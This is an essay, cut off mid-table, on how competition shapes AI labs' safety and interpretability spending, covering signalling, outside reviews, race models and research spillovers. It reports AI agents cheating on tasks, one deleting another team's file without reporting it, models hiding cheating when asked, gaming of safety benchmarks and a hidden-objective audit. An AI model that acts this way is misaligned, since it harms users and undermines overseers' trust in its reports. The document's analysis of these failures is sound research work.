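No study has measured how competition affects the honesty of AI labs. In older industries where buyers or the public can't easily judge the service, there is good evidence both that competition can make firms more honest and that it can make them less honest.

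In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Victor Bennett and colleagues examined 28 million vehicle-emissions tests by more than 11,000 private garages in New York State. The state capped the fee, so garages could not compete freely on price. Drivers wanted their cars to pass, even though other people would breathe the emissions. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and they were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed.

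Credit ratings are a similar case. Companies pay for the ratings of the bonds they issue, and Moody's and Standard & Poor's long dominated this market. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn studied the effect of a third agency, Fitch, whose market share grew more in some industries than in others. Where Fitch's share grew, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, by up to about half a notch for a typical increase, and their ratings became worse at predicting which companies would default. This fits Klein and Leffler's account, since an agency with less future profit to protect has less reason to disappoint a client with a low rating. However, Fitch may have grown fastest in industries that were changing in other ways, which could also explain the results.

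English hospitals showed the opposite pattern. From 2006 the National Health Service let patients choose among hospitals, paid each hospital a fixed national price per treatment and published information about quality. In *Death by Market Power* (2013), Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Carol Propper compared how hospitals with many potential rivals and hospitals with few changed after the reform. Where the Herfindahl-Hirschman index was 10% lower, the share of heart-attack patients who died within 30 days fell by about 3% relative to its earlier level. Spending did not rise. The researchers used heart-attack survival as a sign of how well the whole hospital was run because heart-attack patients rarely choose their hospital.

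The same health service had tried competition in the 1990s, when hospitals negotiated prices and the public had little information about clinical results. Propper, Simon Burgess and Denise Gossage found in 2008 that competition in that period raised heart-attack deaths. Buyers could see waiting times but not the quality of care, and hospitals in competitive areas cut waiting times while letting quality decline.

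| Setting | Who chooses the firm | Price | What buyers can see | Effect of more competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York garages | Car owner | Capped | Pass or fail | More lenient tests |
| Bond ratings | Company being rated | Negotiated | The rating, and defaults years later | Higher, less accurate ratings |
| English hospitals, 1990s | Health authorities and family doctors | Negotiated | Mainly waiting times | More heart-attack deaths |
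| English hospitals, after 2006 | Patients with their doctors | Fixed | Published quality measures | Fewer heart-attack deaths |

Price controls alone don't explain the difference, because garages and the later hospitals both worked under them. Because they couldn't compete on price, both competed harder to please whoever chose them, but patients wanted good care while drivers wanted their cars to pass. Competition helped when the person choosing also bore the harm and could see some of the result.

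The effect of competition on AI labs depends on the kind of harm. A software company whose coding agent deletes its files is like a hospital patient who receives poor care, and competition should push labs to prevent that harm. A customer who wants fewer refusals, and whose use of the model endangers other people, is closer to a car owner who wants a lenient emissions test. A lab that chooses an outside evaluator and can withdraw its access is close to a bond issuer choosing a rating agency. Labs also set their own prices, so even where customers bear the harm, conditions are less favourable than they were for England's hospitals after 2006, when prices were fixed.

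### Interpretability as a signal

Customers can't check how careful a lab is, so they look for signs of it. In Michael Spence's 1973 theory of signalling, a sign is informative only if those who lack the quality find it too expensive to copy. A published interpretability programme does poorly on this test, because a careless lab can hire the same researchers for the same money. If a reputation for care is worth $100 million to a lab and the programme costs $60 million, careful and careless labs both gain by funding it. It would separate them only if it cost careless labs more than $100 million. Good papers show that a lab has money and talented staff, but they are little evidence of whether its managers would delay a release because of what those staff found.

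Giving up revenue is harder to fake. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an exchange in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered critics by listing costly things the company had done for safety, including delaying its Mythos model, running very strict filters against biological weapons and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz's summary of the list does not mention interpretability, perhaps because it costs so little by comparison. His summary of the critics' list includes the company's decision to drop its unilateral commitment to slow or stop when it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei conceded that one could find an ulterior motive for each of his examples.

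A lab can also signal that it is careful by admitting faults. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report, among other things, that it had trained directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run and had let unmonitored agents reach sensitive resources. A careless lab has more such facts to hide, so this kind of openness would hurt it more, but outsiders still cannot tell what a lab has left out.

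Unlike customers, regulators can demand documents and decide how strict the rules will be, so a lab may fund visible safety work partly to persuade them that strict rules are unnecessary. But lighter rules benefit every lab, including those that didn't fund such work, so each lab has less reason to fund it.

### Competition for researchers

Labs also compete for staff who care about safety, which can support investment in interpretability even if customers are indifferent to it. Suppose 500 researchers would each want $200,000 more a year to work at a lab they thought careless. A reputation for taking safety seriously would then save the lab $100 million a year in pay, more than the cost of a fifty-person interpretability team. That reputation is worth more when more labs bid for the same people, because a researcher who loses faith in one employer can quickly find another. Low product prices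 don't remove this incentive, provided the lab can still afford to hire.

Researchers are harder to mislead than customers because many can judge a technical paper, and they often know people inside the lab. Once hired, they see which findings managers act on, and they can resign and tell others. Recruitment therefore gives a lab some reason to do useful internal work as well as publish.

Interpretability may attract recruits better than other safety work. It uses many of the same engineering skills as ordinary model development, so a young researcher can enter it without closing off a well-paid career. In online discussions, some AI safety researchers suspect that labs sponsor interpretability internships partly because the interns may later move to commercial teams. Others doubt that labs plan hiring this way. Neither side has produced hiring data, so the size of the effect is unknown.

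Part of what a lab gains from recruiting comes at its rivals' expense. When it hires a rival's best interpretability researcher, the rival loses roughly as much as the lab gains, and the total amount of interpretability research may not increase. The total grows only if good jobs draw new people into the field, which takes years.

### Why papers win over internal tools

Labs gain reputation from work that outsiders notice. Suppose a lab can spend $10 million on one of two projects. A striking paper would bring in $12 million through reputation and prevent $1 million of damage from faults in the lab's own products. An internal monitor would bring in $2 million through reputation and prevent $9 million of damage. The lab gains $13 million from the paper and $11 million from the monitor, so it chooses the paper, although the monitor prevents nine times as much damage. Publishing details of the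 monitor would raise its reputational value but could help people evade it.

The same pressure affects what counts as safety. *Safetywashing* (2024), by Richard Ren and colleagues, is named for the practice of presenting ordinary capability gains as progress on safety. For each of dozens of models, they combined the scores on standard capability tests into a single number, then checked how closely that number tracked scores on safety tests. The correlation was around 0.8 for several popular safety tests, including TruthfulQA, which is supposed to measure whether a model repeats common falsehoods. A lab could improve its score on such a test simply by training a bigger model. Other tests, including some for bias, did not track capability this way. The study did not cover interpretability, where the corresponding danger is an attractive account of a model's internals that nobody uses to make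 the model safer.

The debate is now about whether models have learned to pass the tests. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that outsiders can hardly tell whether a lab's training has made a model safer or merely taught it to game the alignment benchmarks. She also thinks most of the labs' statements about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove. She wants outside investigators to publish their evidence, partly so other scientists can spot an evaluator who has been too friendly to a lab. That would address the problem Becker and Milbourn found in credit ratings.

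Anthropic's interpretability team has turned towards monitoring and other immediately useful work, which is less likely to impress outsiders than an ambitious account of how models think. This suggests that the lab has reasons besides signalling for funding the team.

### What outsiders can verify

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, now reviews some of Anthropic's claims. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) set out eight claims to support the company's view that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. One was that severe misalignment was very unlikely to affect a model's behaviour generally without the company knowing.

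Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. If limited ability keeps the risk low, that reassurance will fade as models improve, and a lab will need better evidence about what happens inside them.

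The review was light, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. METR's earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had found that a previous report, from February 2026, did not adequately support its conclusion.

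Rivalry between labs limits what METR can show the public. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined private material on how far AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers could see the conclusions but had to trust METR about much of the evidence. This reason for secrecy becomes stronger the more closely rivals follow one another, and it would apply to any interpretability result that also helps to build better models.

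Access to private reports reveals differences between public and private claims. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two accounts Anthropic gave of how much AI had sped up its research. In August the company told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In its private report, it gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. The public statement was consistent with that estimate but sounded more certain than the company was.

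Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. Anthropic has since given METR staff access similar to that of employees, but it still decides whether to grant that access. The objection is fair about control, since METR cannot stop a release. It is weaker about METR's value as a source of information, because a captured evaluator would be unlikely to have published such critical reviews.

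Comparing labs requires giving them all the same test. Most public data on AI model safety come from the developers' own tests, as InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) points out. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how models perform on 17 safety benchmarks. The company keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data.

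*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a benchmark that measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, a user asked for more free space in a shared storage area. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

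| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven of 20 places. But Google's three models range from 8% to 63%, so a lab's reputation is a poor guide to any one of its products. A company choosing an agent can now compare models directly, which raises the chance of exposure in the reputation inequality and makes the market a little more like the English hospital market after 2006.

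A low score still needs careful reading because it can depend on how the tester words the rules. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) asked OpenAI's Astra to play chess as a test of its own ability. The model used a chess program in all 20 games, but in none of five after Hoang added a definition of "own ability" that called for the model's own reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute got a worse result on cybersecurity tasks in July 2026. All five frontier models it tested cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

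A lab does better on Gray Swan's tracker when its models cheat less, whether or not interpretability is the reason. To compare labs' interpretability, an outside body could hide a known flaw in a model and see whose researchers find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a test of this kind in 2025. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only chat with the model, failed. If rival labs took the same test and an independent body published the results, customers and job candidates would have a much better reason to believe one lab's claims over another's.

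## The race to be first

Customers and recruits may reward a lab for careful work, but that reward matters less if most of the profit goes to whichever lab first builds a far more capable model. In such a race, any delay hurts a lab's chances of being first, even if no customer notices it. Several economists and AI researchers have built formal models of these races, but none includes a separate decision about how much a lab spends on interpretability.

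### Trading safety for a better chance of winning

The best-known model is also the simplest. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. (The journal *AI & Society* published the paper in 2016.) Each team has a capability *c* that it cannot change, and it chooses a level of safety precautions *s* between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Precautions slow it down, so

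score = *c* − *s*

The team with the highest score wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team's payoff is

- 1 if its own AI works
- 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works
- 0 if there is a disaster

Armstrong and colleagues call *e* enmity. When *e* is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when it is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. For companies, *e* is better read as the share of the prize that losers miss. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. When µ is large, differences in skill mostly decide the race, and a team gains little by skimping on precautions.

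Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that lowers its precautions by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning, instead of losing to an equally careful rival, is worth *s* × *e*. But in the one case in *n* where the team would have won anyway, it has added ε to the chance of a disaster. It stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

*s* × *e* / µ = 1 / *n*, so *s* = µ / (*e* × *n*)

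If this comes to more than 1, teams take full precautions. When µ and *e* are both 1, two teams take half the possible precautions and five teams take a fifth. Every team would be better off if they all took full precautions, but any one team could then gain by taking slightly fewer.

Precautions also depend on what the teams know. A team that knows only its own capability cuts precautions most when it is weak. If all capabilities are public, the leader takes precautions of Δ / *e*, where Δ is its lead over the second team, because at that level the second team no longer gains by cutting precautions to catch up. The table shows the chance of a disaster under these formulas when µ is 1.

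| What teams know | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

The danger rises with the number of teams in every row, and it falls as enmity decreases. But adding teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. With µ at 5 and *e* at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3.0% to 1.3%, because a weak and careless team is less likely to win against more rivals.

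Armstrong and colleagues concluded that teams are safest when they know nothing. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, view openness more favourably. Rivals who can see each other's capability may find that they are far apart and compete less, or find that they are close and cut safety drastically. Overall, they conclude that public information is less risky than private information, except in highly decisive races, where a small advantage largely determines who wins.

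The formula for the leader is probably the most relevant to frontier labs, since public benchmarks show roughly where each lab stands. OpenAI and Anthropic had the same model score in November 2026, which makes Δ close to zero, and the formula then puts the leader's precautions close to zero too. Both labs clearly take more precautions than that. The race model leaves out customers, reputations, laws and managers who care about safety for its own sake, so it shows which way a race pushes labs but little about how far they will go.

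### Splitting a limited budget

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays AGI. When more firms split the same total resources, they shift some from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

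This is the closest any of the models comes to predicting a lab's safety share, although it covers all safety work, not just interpretability. It also depends on the total being fixed. In practice, a new lab usually brings its own investors and chips, so entry can increase total spending on safety even if each lab devotes a smaller fraction to it.

When there are more than a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in an article from the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

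An invented example makes the reasoning clearer. Suppose winning is worth $100 billion to a lab if all goes well, a catastrophe would cost every lab $300 billion, and the chance of a catastrophe is 30% whoever wins. The winner can expect

0.7 × $100 billion − 0.3 × $300 billion = −$20 billion

A lab that loses the race has an expected loss of $90 billion. The winner bears that loss too, so it doesn't affect the comparison between winning and losing, and winning is worth $70 billion more than losing. Yet all the labs would be better off if nobody built the technology. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the same point about AGI races in general.

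The cost cancels completely only if a lab's choice has no effect on the danger. With two evenly matched labs in this example, each expects to lose $55 billion by racing. If one of them could halve the chance of catastrophe to 15% by withdrawing, it would expect to lose only $45 billion, so it would do better to withdraw. A lab that makes up a large part of the frontier therefore has more reason to hold back than one of many small labs.

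In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because they spend part of the increase on safety. Above a critical number of firms, it makes AGI more dangerous. The model may explain why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology and ask for regulation while continuing to invest in it. Rules that applied to every firm would relieve each one of the pressure to keep up.

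### What a lab needs before it accepts a month's delay

Gan (2026) tries to quantify that pressure in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins with an AI able to automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its compute to devote to capability research. Gan holds safety research at 5% of compute, and the rest goes to serving customers. Because labs cannot respond to the race by cutting safety work, the results concern only speed.

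A catastrophe at any lab destroys what every lab stands to earn. Slower research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability, but it also exposes everyone for longer to models that are already dangerous. Gan measures danger as a cumulative hazard *H*, where the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). The "value of a month" is the net fall in *H* when research slows enough to delay arrival by a month.

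A lab that arrives a month earlier gains in two ways:

1. It receives its earnings sooner, which is worth the monthly discount rate *r*.
2. It is more likely to win the commercial prize. A month's head start multiplies its odds against any one rival by e^κ, so κ measures how much arriving early matters. For *N* labs that start level, this is worth κ(*N* − 1)π / *N*.

Here π is the prize's share of everything at stake. If the winner gets Π and every lab also has *B* whether it wins or not,

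π = Π / (Π + *NB*)

Against these gains, one lab's speed adds only one *N*th of the industry's hazard. The lab accepts another month of delay only if

(value of a month) / *N* ≥ *r* + κ(*N* − 1)π / *N*

Multiplying by *N* gives the hurdle that the value of a month has to clear:

hurdle = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

A common rule that slowed every lab equally would leave each lab's chance of winning unchanged and would count the hazard to every lab. Its hurdle is *r*. The two hurdles differ by the hazard externality, (*N* − 1)*r*, plus business stealing, κ(*N* − 1)π. Gan's hazard externality includes only the other labs' losses and omits harm to the public, so even the common rule would probably let labs move faster than society would want.

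Gan sets *r* at 0.25% a month, κ at 0.075 and Π at three times *B*. At these values, a lab with a year's head start has 2.5 times the odds of an otherwise equal rival.

| | Discounting | Hazard externality | Business stealing | Hurdle, % a month | Compute on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
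| Two labs racing | 0.25 | 0.25 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 0.25 | 0.50 | 7.5 | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four labs racing | 0.25 | 0.75 | 9.6 | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose κ so that three racing labs would take exactly 18 months. The 69 months is the model's own result. Nobody has measured how much a head start is worth to a frontier lab, so the table shows what would follow if such a race were under way.

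Whether the hurdle rises with the number of labs also depends on how much danger each new lab is assumed to add. In the table, labs racing at a common pace produce the same total danger however many there are, so each lab's share shrinks as more join. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, Gan's formula gives hurdles of 7.5%, 8.3%, 8.0% and 7.5% for two, three, four and five labs. Beyond three, each lab then races a little less hard, though total danger still rises because there are more labs. Polborn (2025), writing alone, also found that danger requires at least two competitors but that further competitors make all of them less reckless. It is therefore less certain that adding more labs makes the race harder than that having at least one close rival does.

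### How the result changes with the danger

Some experts would put the danger far below 75%, so Gan repeats the exercise at 25%, again choosing κ so that three racing labs take 18 months.

| | Danger at full speed 75% | Danger at full speed 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Racing hurdle, % a month | 8.3 | 1.7 |
| Racing hurdle as a multiple of the common rule's | 33 | 6.9 |
| Chance of catastrophe under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
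| Part of the gap in risk due to the prize, if removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Part due to the prize, if removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two | 65% | 44% |

The last three rows show how much the prize and the hazard externality each contribute to making racing more dangerous than a common rule. Their shares depend on which is removed first, because the two causes reinforce each other. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger it creates will chase a prize harder. At the lower level of danger, the hazard externality explains more of the gap than the prize does.

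If the danger of a full-speed takeoff is 25%, much less competition produces the same race. By Gan's formula, κ is then about 0.01, so a year's head start improves a lab's odds by about 12% instead of multiplying them by 2.5. If the danger is below about 11.8%, no value of κ produces the assumed race, because discounting and the hazard externality alone would push labs past it. In surveys, AI researchers' median estimates of the danger are 5 to 10%, but these do not assume a full-speed takeoff and so should be lower than the model's figure.

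The calibration also fails when the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months. A longer takeoff changes little. If racing labs took 36 months, a common rule would extend the takeoff to 84 months and lower the risk from 75% to 4%.

### When danger slows the race

In Gan's model, labs choose a speed once, but real labs can watch one another and adjust. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for AI companies to slow down so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of several rivals supported the idea. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government making them.

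Two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold rises at a steady rate *g*, measured as a fraction of full speed. A disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible only while the leading firm is above the threshold, and the risk may grow the further above it the firm gets. A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability improves and shrinks at rate β as its rival's improves.

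Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing in a single number, the effective hazard, and find two cutoffs:

| Effective hazard | What the firms can settle into |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing |
| Between the cutoffs | Either racing or keeping pace with safety |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Keeping pace with safety; racing forever is no longer stable |

The factor 1 − *g* is how much faster a racing firm advances than one that keeps pace with safety. Profits grow at α − β when both firms advance and at α when only one does, so a firm that could advance alone has more to gain from speed.

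In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is one half, so the effective hazard of 0.9 lies between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1. A leader facing a rival that always races gets a payoff of 0.3448 by racing too and 0.3396 by slowing until the rival catches up, so it races. If it expected the rival to slow down after catching up, it would slow down first. The same two firms facing the same danger can therefore race or not, depending on what each expects the other to do.

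Above the upper cutoff, a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does. Shared danger can therefore restrain firms that care only about their own profits, so competition does not always produce a race to the bottom. But the firms have to know how large the danger is, and each has to see what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms whose progress stays hidden until they release a product. A firm can then build a lead before its rival reacts, and longer delays make restraint harder to sustain at moderate levels of danger. It also becomes possible for both firms to race at any level of danger, though this result uses a weaker test of stability than the table does.

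In this model, safety research advances on its own, and neither firm pays for it. Faster progress in safety lowers both cutoffs, which makes restraint easier to sustain. Interpretability research could contribute to that progress, but neither firm in the model has a reason to fund it.

### How people behave in a simulated race

Experiments can partly test whether people respond to their rivals in this way. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338 who played in pairs. Each player ran a company and chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward one step, while Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps and paid more in that round. The game lasted at least five rounds and about nine on average, and the player in front at the end won 100 points,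 worth £2.

A winner could then lose everything. The probability was the fraction of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. Over nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would get 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe would expect about 61 points in the 10% group, 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group.

Players chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time in the 10% group, 55.8% in the 60% group and 56.4% in the 90% group. The researchers had registered the comparison between the 60% and 90% groups in advance, and found essentially no difference (0.03 standard deviations). The 10% group, which they added after seeing how people in the first two groups played, differed from each of the others by about a third of a standard deviation. Players' scores on a separate test of risk appetite did not predict their choices.

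The clearest pattern was that players copied each other. In the main analysis, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. In an analysis that accounted for some pairs taking more risks than others throughout, the odds were about 1.3 times as high, and the effect just missed statistical significance.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.11). But among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again. All of these patterns came from exploratory analysis.

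The experiment also does not show that competition causes unsafe choices, because every player had exactly one rival and there was no comparison group without rivals. Players also bore the risk of their own choices, whereas in a real race much of the danger would fall on others. The copying does fit the middle range in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a firm's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. This gives some reason to think that if one lab visibly cut its safety work, other labs would cut theirs in response, although strangers playing for £2 are in a very different position from a company's board.

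### Releasing early or letting a rival go first

A race can also affect how soon a lab releases a finished model. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study two firms that can each release a model now or test it privately and decide later. If a released model turns out to be unsafe, the firm pays for part of the harm and withdraws it. The first firm to release gets a larger share of the later market. Because labs build their models in similar ways, if one model is safe, the other is more likely to be safe too.

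An example with invented numbers shows how this produces a race. Suppose each model has a 20% chance of being unsafe. A safe model earns $10 million in the first period and an unsafe one costs $50 million, so releasing now loses $2 million on average. Private testing would reveal whether a model is safe, for free. If both models are safe, the later market is worth $15 million, and releasing first raises a firm's share of it from 50% to 70%, a gain of $3 million. If the models are always either both safe or both unsafe, both are safe 80% of the time, so the expected gain is $2.4 million and the firm releases now. If each model's safety is independent of the other's, both are safe only 64% of the time, so the expected gain is $1.92 million and the firm waits. When both firms release early, each loses $2 million on average and neither gains market share.

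Competition can also make firms release too late. If private testing is poor and the models are very similar, each firm wants the other to release first and reveal whether the technology is safe. One or both may then wait even when the two together would earn more by releasing. As the chance of an unsafe model rises, firms go from releasing too early to waiting too long. Once that chance is high enough, neither firm would release early with or without competition.

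Better testing does not always reduce the rush. When a firm learns more from its own tests than it would from a rival's release, the rival's early release makes the firm more eager to follow at once, and both may hurry for fear of missing out. The model covers the timing of releases and does not include spending on safety. It is still relevant to interpretability because examining an AI system's internals before release is a form of private testing, which a firm forgoes if it releases at once.

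### Which interpretability work would survive

The implications for interpretability have to be inferred, since none of these models derives them. The effect of a race should depend mainly on when a project benefits the lab and whether it slows the lab down.

In Gan's baseline, three racing labs each have a one-in-three chance of winning, and the chance that no catastrophe intervenes is one in four. A project that would earn a lab $100 million after the race, and only if that lab wins, is therefore worth about $8 million today after discounting. Under a common rule it would be worth about $26 million, even though the payoff would come more than four years later, because the labs would be much more likely to survive to collect it. A racing lab would therefore tend to cut long-term work first, such as trying to explain fully how a model works.

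This depends heavily on how dangerous the lab thinks the race is. At Gan's lower figure of 25%, the same project is worth about $24 million in the race and $28 million under a common rule, a small difference. Managers who think catastrophe is unlikely therefore have little reason on this account to drop long-term research, though they may still move its staff to work that improves the next model.

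Another argument for long-term work is that, in Gan's model, safety knowledge gained early lowers the danger at every later stage, so a discovery is worth more now than near the end. But a lab in a three-way race counts only a third of the danger it prevents at its own frontier. It may also expect AI to do much of the research within a couple of years, which is a reason to put off work that isn't urgent.

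Anthropic's interpretability team shifted towards immediately useful work, as one would expect of a lab in a race. But the team also had technical reasons for the shift, so it is weak evidence of competitive pressure.

The race to be first should also discourage investigations that delay a release. Suppose an interpretability team finds something odd and asks for a month to look into it. By Gan's formula, with three labs and a 75% chance of catastrophe, the lab should agree only if the delay would lower that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, to 74.3%. If being first brought no advantage, a reduction of 0.06 points would be enough. Few single findings could be expected to lead to a 0.7-point reduction, so a lab that considered only its own payoff would usually release the model and investigate afterwards.

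A race gives labs more reason to make such checks faster. Armstrong and colleagues assume that each unit of precaution costs one unit of score. If it cost *k* units instead, the same reasoning would give

*s* = µ / (*k* × *e* × *n*)

Halving *k* doubles the precautions that teams take. With five teams and µ and *e* both equal to 1, the chance of a disaster falls from 80% to 60%. An interpretability tool that examined a model in a day instead of two weeks would have this effect, and so would a probe that ran during training without delaying it. Labs would probably keep using such tools in a race, especially if large customers or a regulator will not accept a model without the check.

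Work that speeds up training should do better still. In Gan's baseline, arriving a month earlier raises a racing lab's expected payoff by 2.75% before the lab accounts for the added danger, compared with 0.25% if there were no prize for speed. If researchers can use a model's internals to find out why a training run is going wrong, a racing lab will want more of those researchers. Its interpretability budget could then grow without its understanding of dangerous behaviour improving, and faster training would bring more dangerous models sooner. A rise in interpretability spending during a race is therefore an ambiguous sign unless we know what the work is for.

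Labs could also use interpretability to learn how dangerous their models are, which Fudenberg and Koh assume firms already know. Evidence that the danger lay above the upper cutoff would give even a selfish leader a reason to slow down. Reassuring evidence might instead convince labs that racing is safe enough. If the danger lay between the cutoffs, a lab would gain little by slowing down unless its rivals also believed the finding.

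## Sharing findings and relying on rivals' research

An interpretability finding can change how rivals behave only if they learn of it. But when a lab publishes its findings, its rivals can use them without paying for the work, and rivals that expect this may do less research of their own.

### Why a lab might wait for others

A published interpretability method is close to what economists call a public good, something that isn't used up when people use it and that nobody can make them pay for. Suppose a method costs $10 million to develop and is worth $6 million to each of five labs. No lab will develop it alone, even though it is worth $30 million to the five together.

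A method that would pay for itself can also go undeveloped. If it is worth $12 million to each lab, any of them could develop it and gain $2 million, but a lab that waits gains the full $12 million if a rival does the work. Suppose the labs are alike, decide at the same moment and can't coordinate. Each then develops the method with a probability *p* at which working and waiting pay equally well:

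(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1) = cost / value

The left side is the chance that none of the other *n* − 1 labs does the work. With two labs, the chance that at least one develops the method is 31%. With five, it falls to 20%, because each lab has more rivals to wait for. Real labs can watch one another, and some have more to gain than others, so one of them will often go first.

### When rivals do more research together

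Labs could avoid this problem by deciding on the research jointly. d’Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, worked out when that increases the amount of research. Their model covers research in general. Two firms sell the same product, and research lowers the cost of making it:

- price = *a* − *b* × (total output)
- firm 1's cost per unit = *A* − *x*₁ − β × *x*₂
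- firm 1's spending on research = γ × *x*₁² / 2

Here *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the amounts of research the two firms do. The spillover parameter β is the fraction of one firm's cost saving that its rival gets for free. If β is 0, the rival gets nothing, and if β is 1, it benefits as much as the firm that did the research.

The firms choose their research first and then compete for customers. If each chooses its research separately, both do

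*x* = (*a* − *A*)(2 − β) / (4.5*b*γ − (2 − β)(1 + β))

If they choose research together to maximise their joint profit, but still compete for customers, each does

*x* = (*a* − *A*)(1 + β) / (4.5*b*γ − (1 + β)²)

The second amount is larger when β is above one half, because 1 + β then exceeds 2 − β. A firm's research lowers its rival's costs but also makes the firm a tougher competitor. Above one half, the rival gains on balance, and a firm choosing alone ignores that gain and does too little research. Below one half, the rival loses on balance, so firms that decide together do less research.

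The table works this out for *a* = 110, *A* = 50, *b* = 1 and γ = 4.

| β | Research by each firm, chosen separately | Chosen jointly | Best for society |
|---|---|---|---|
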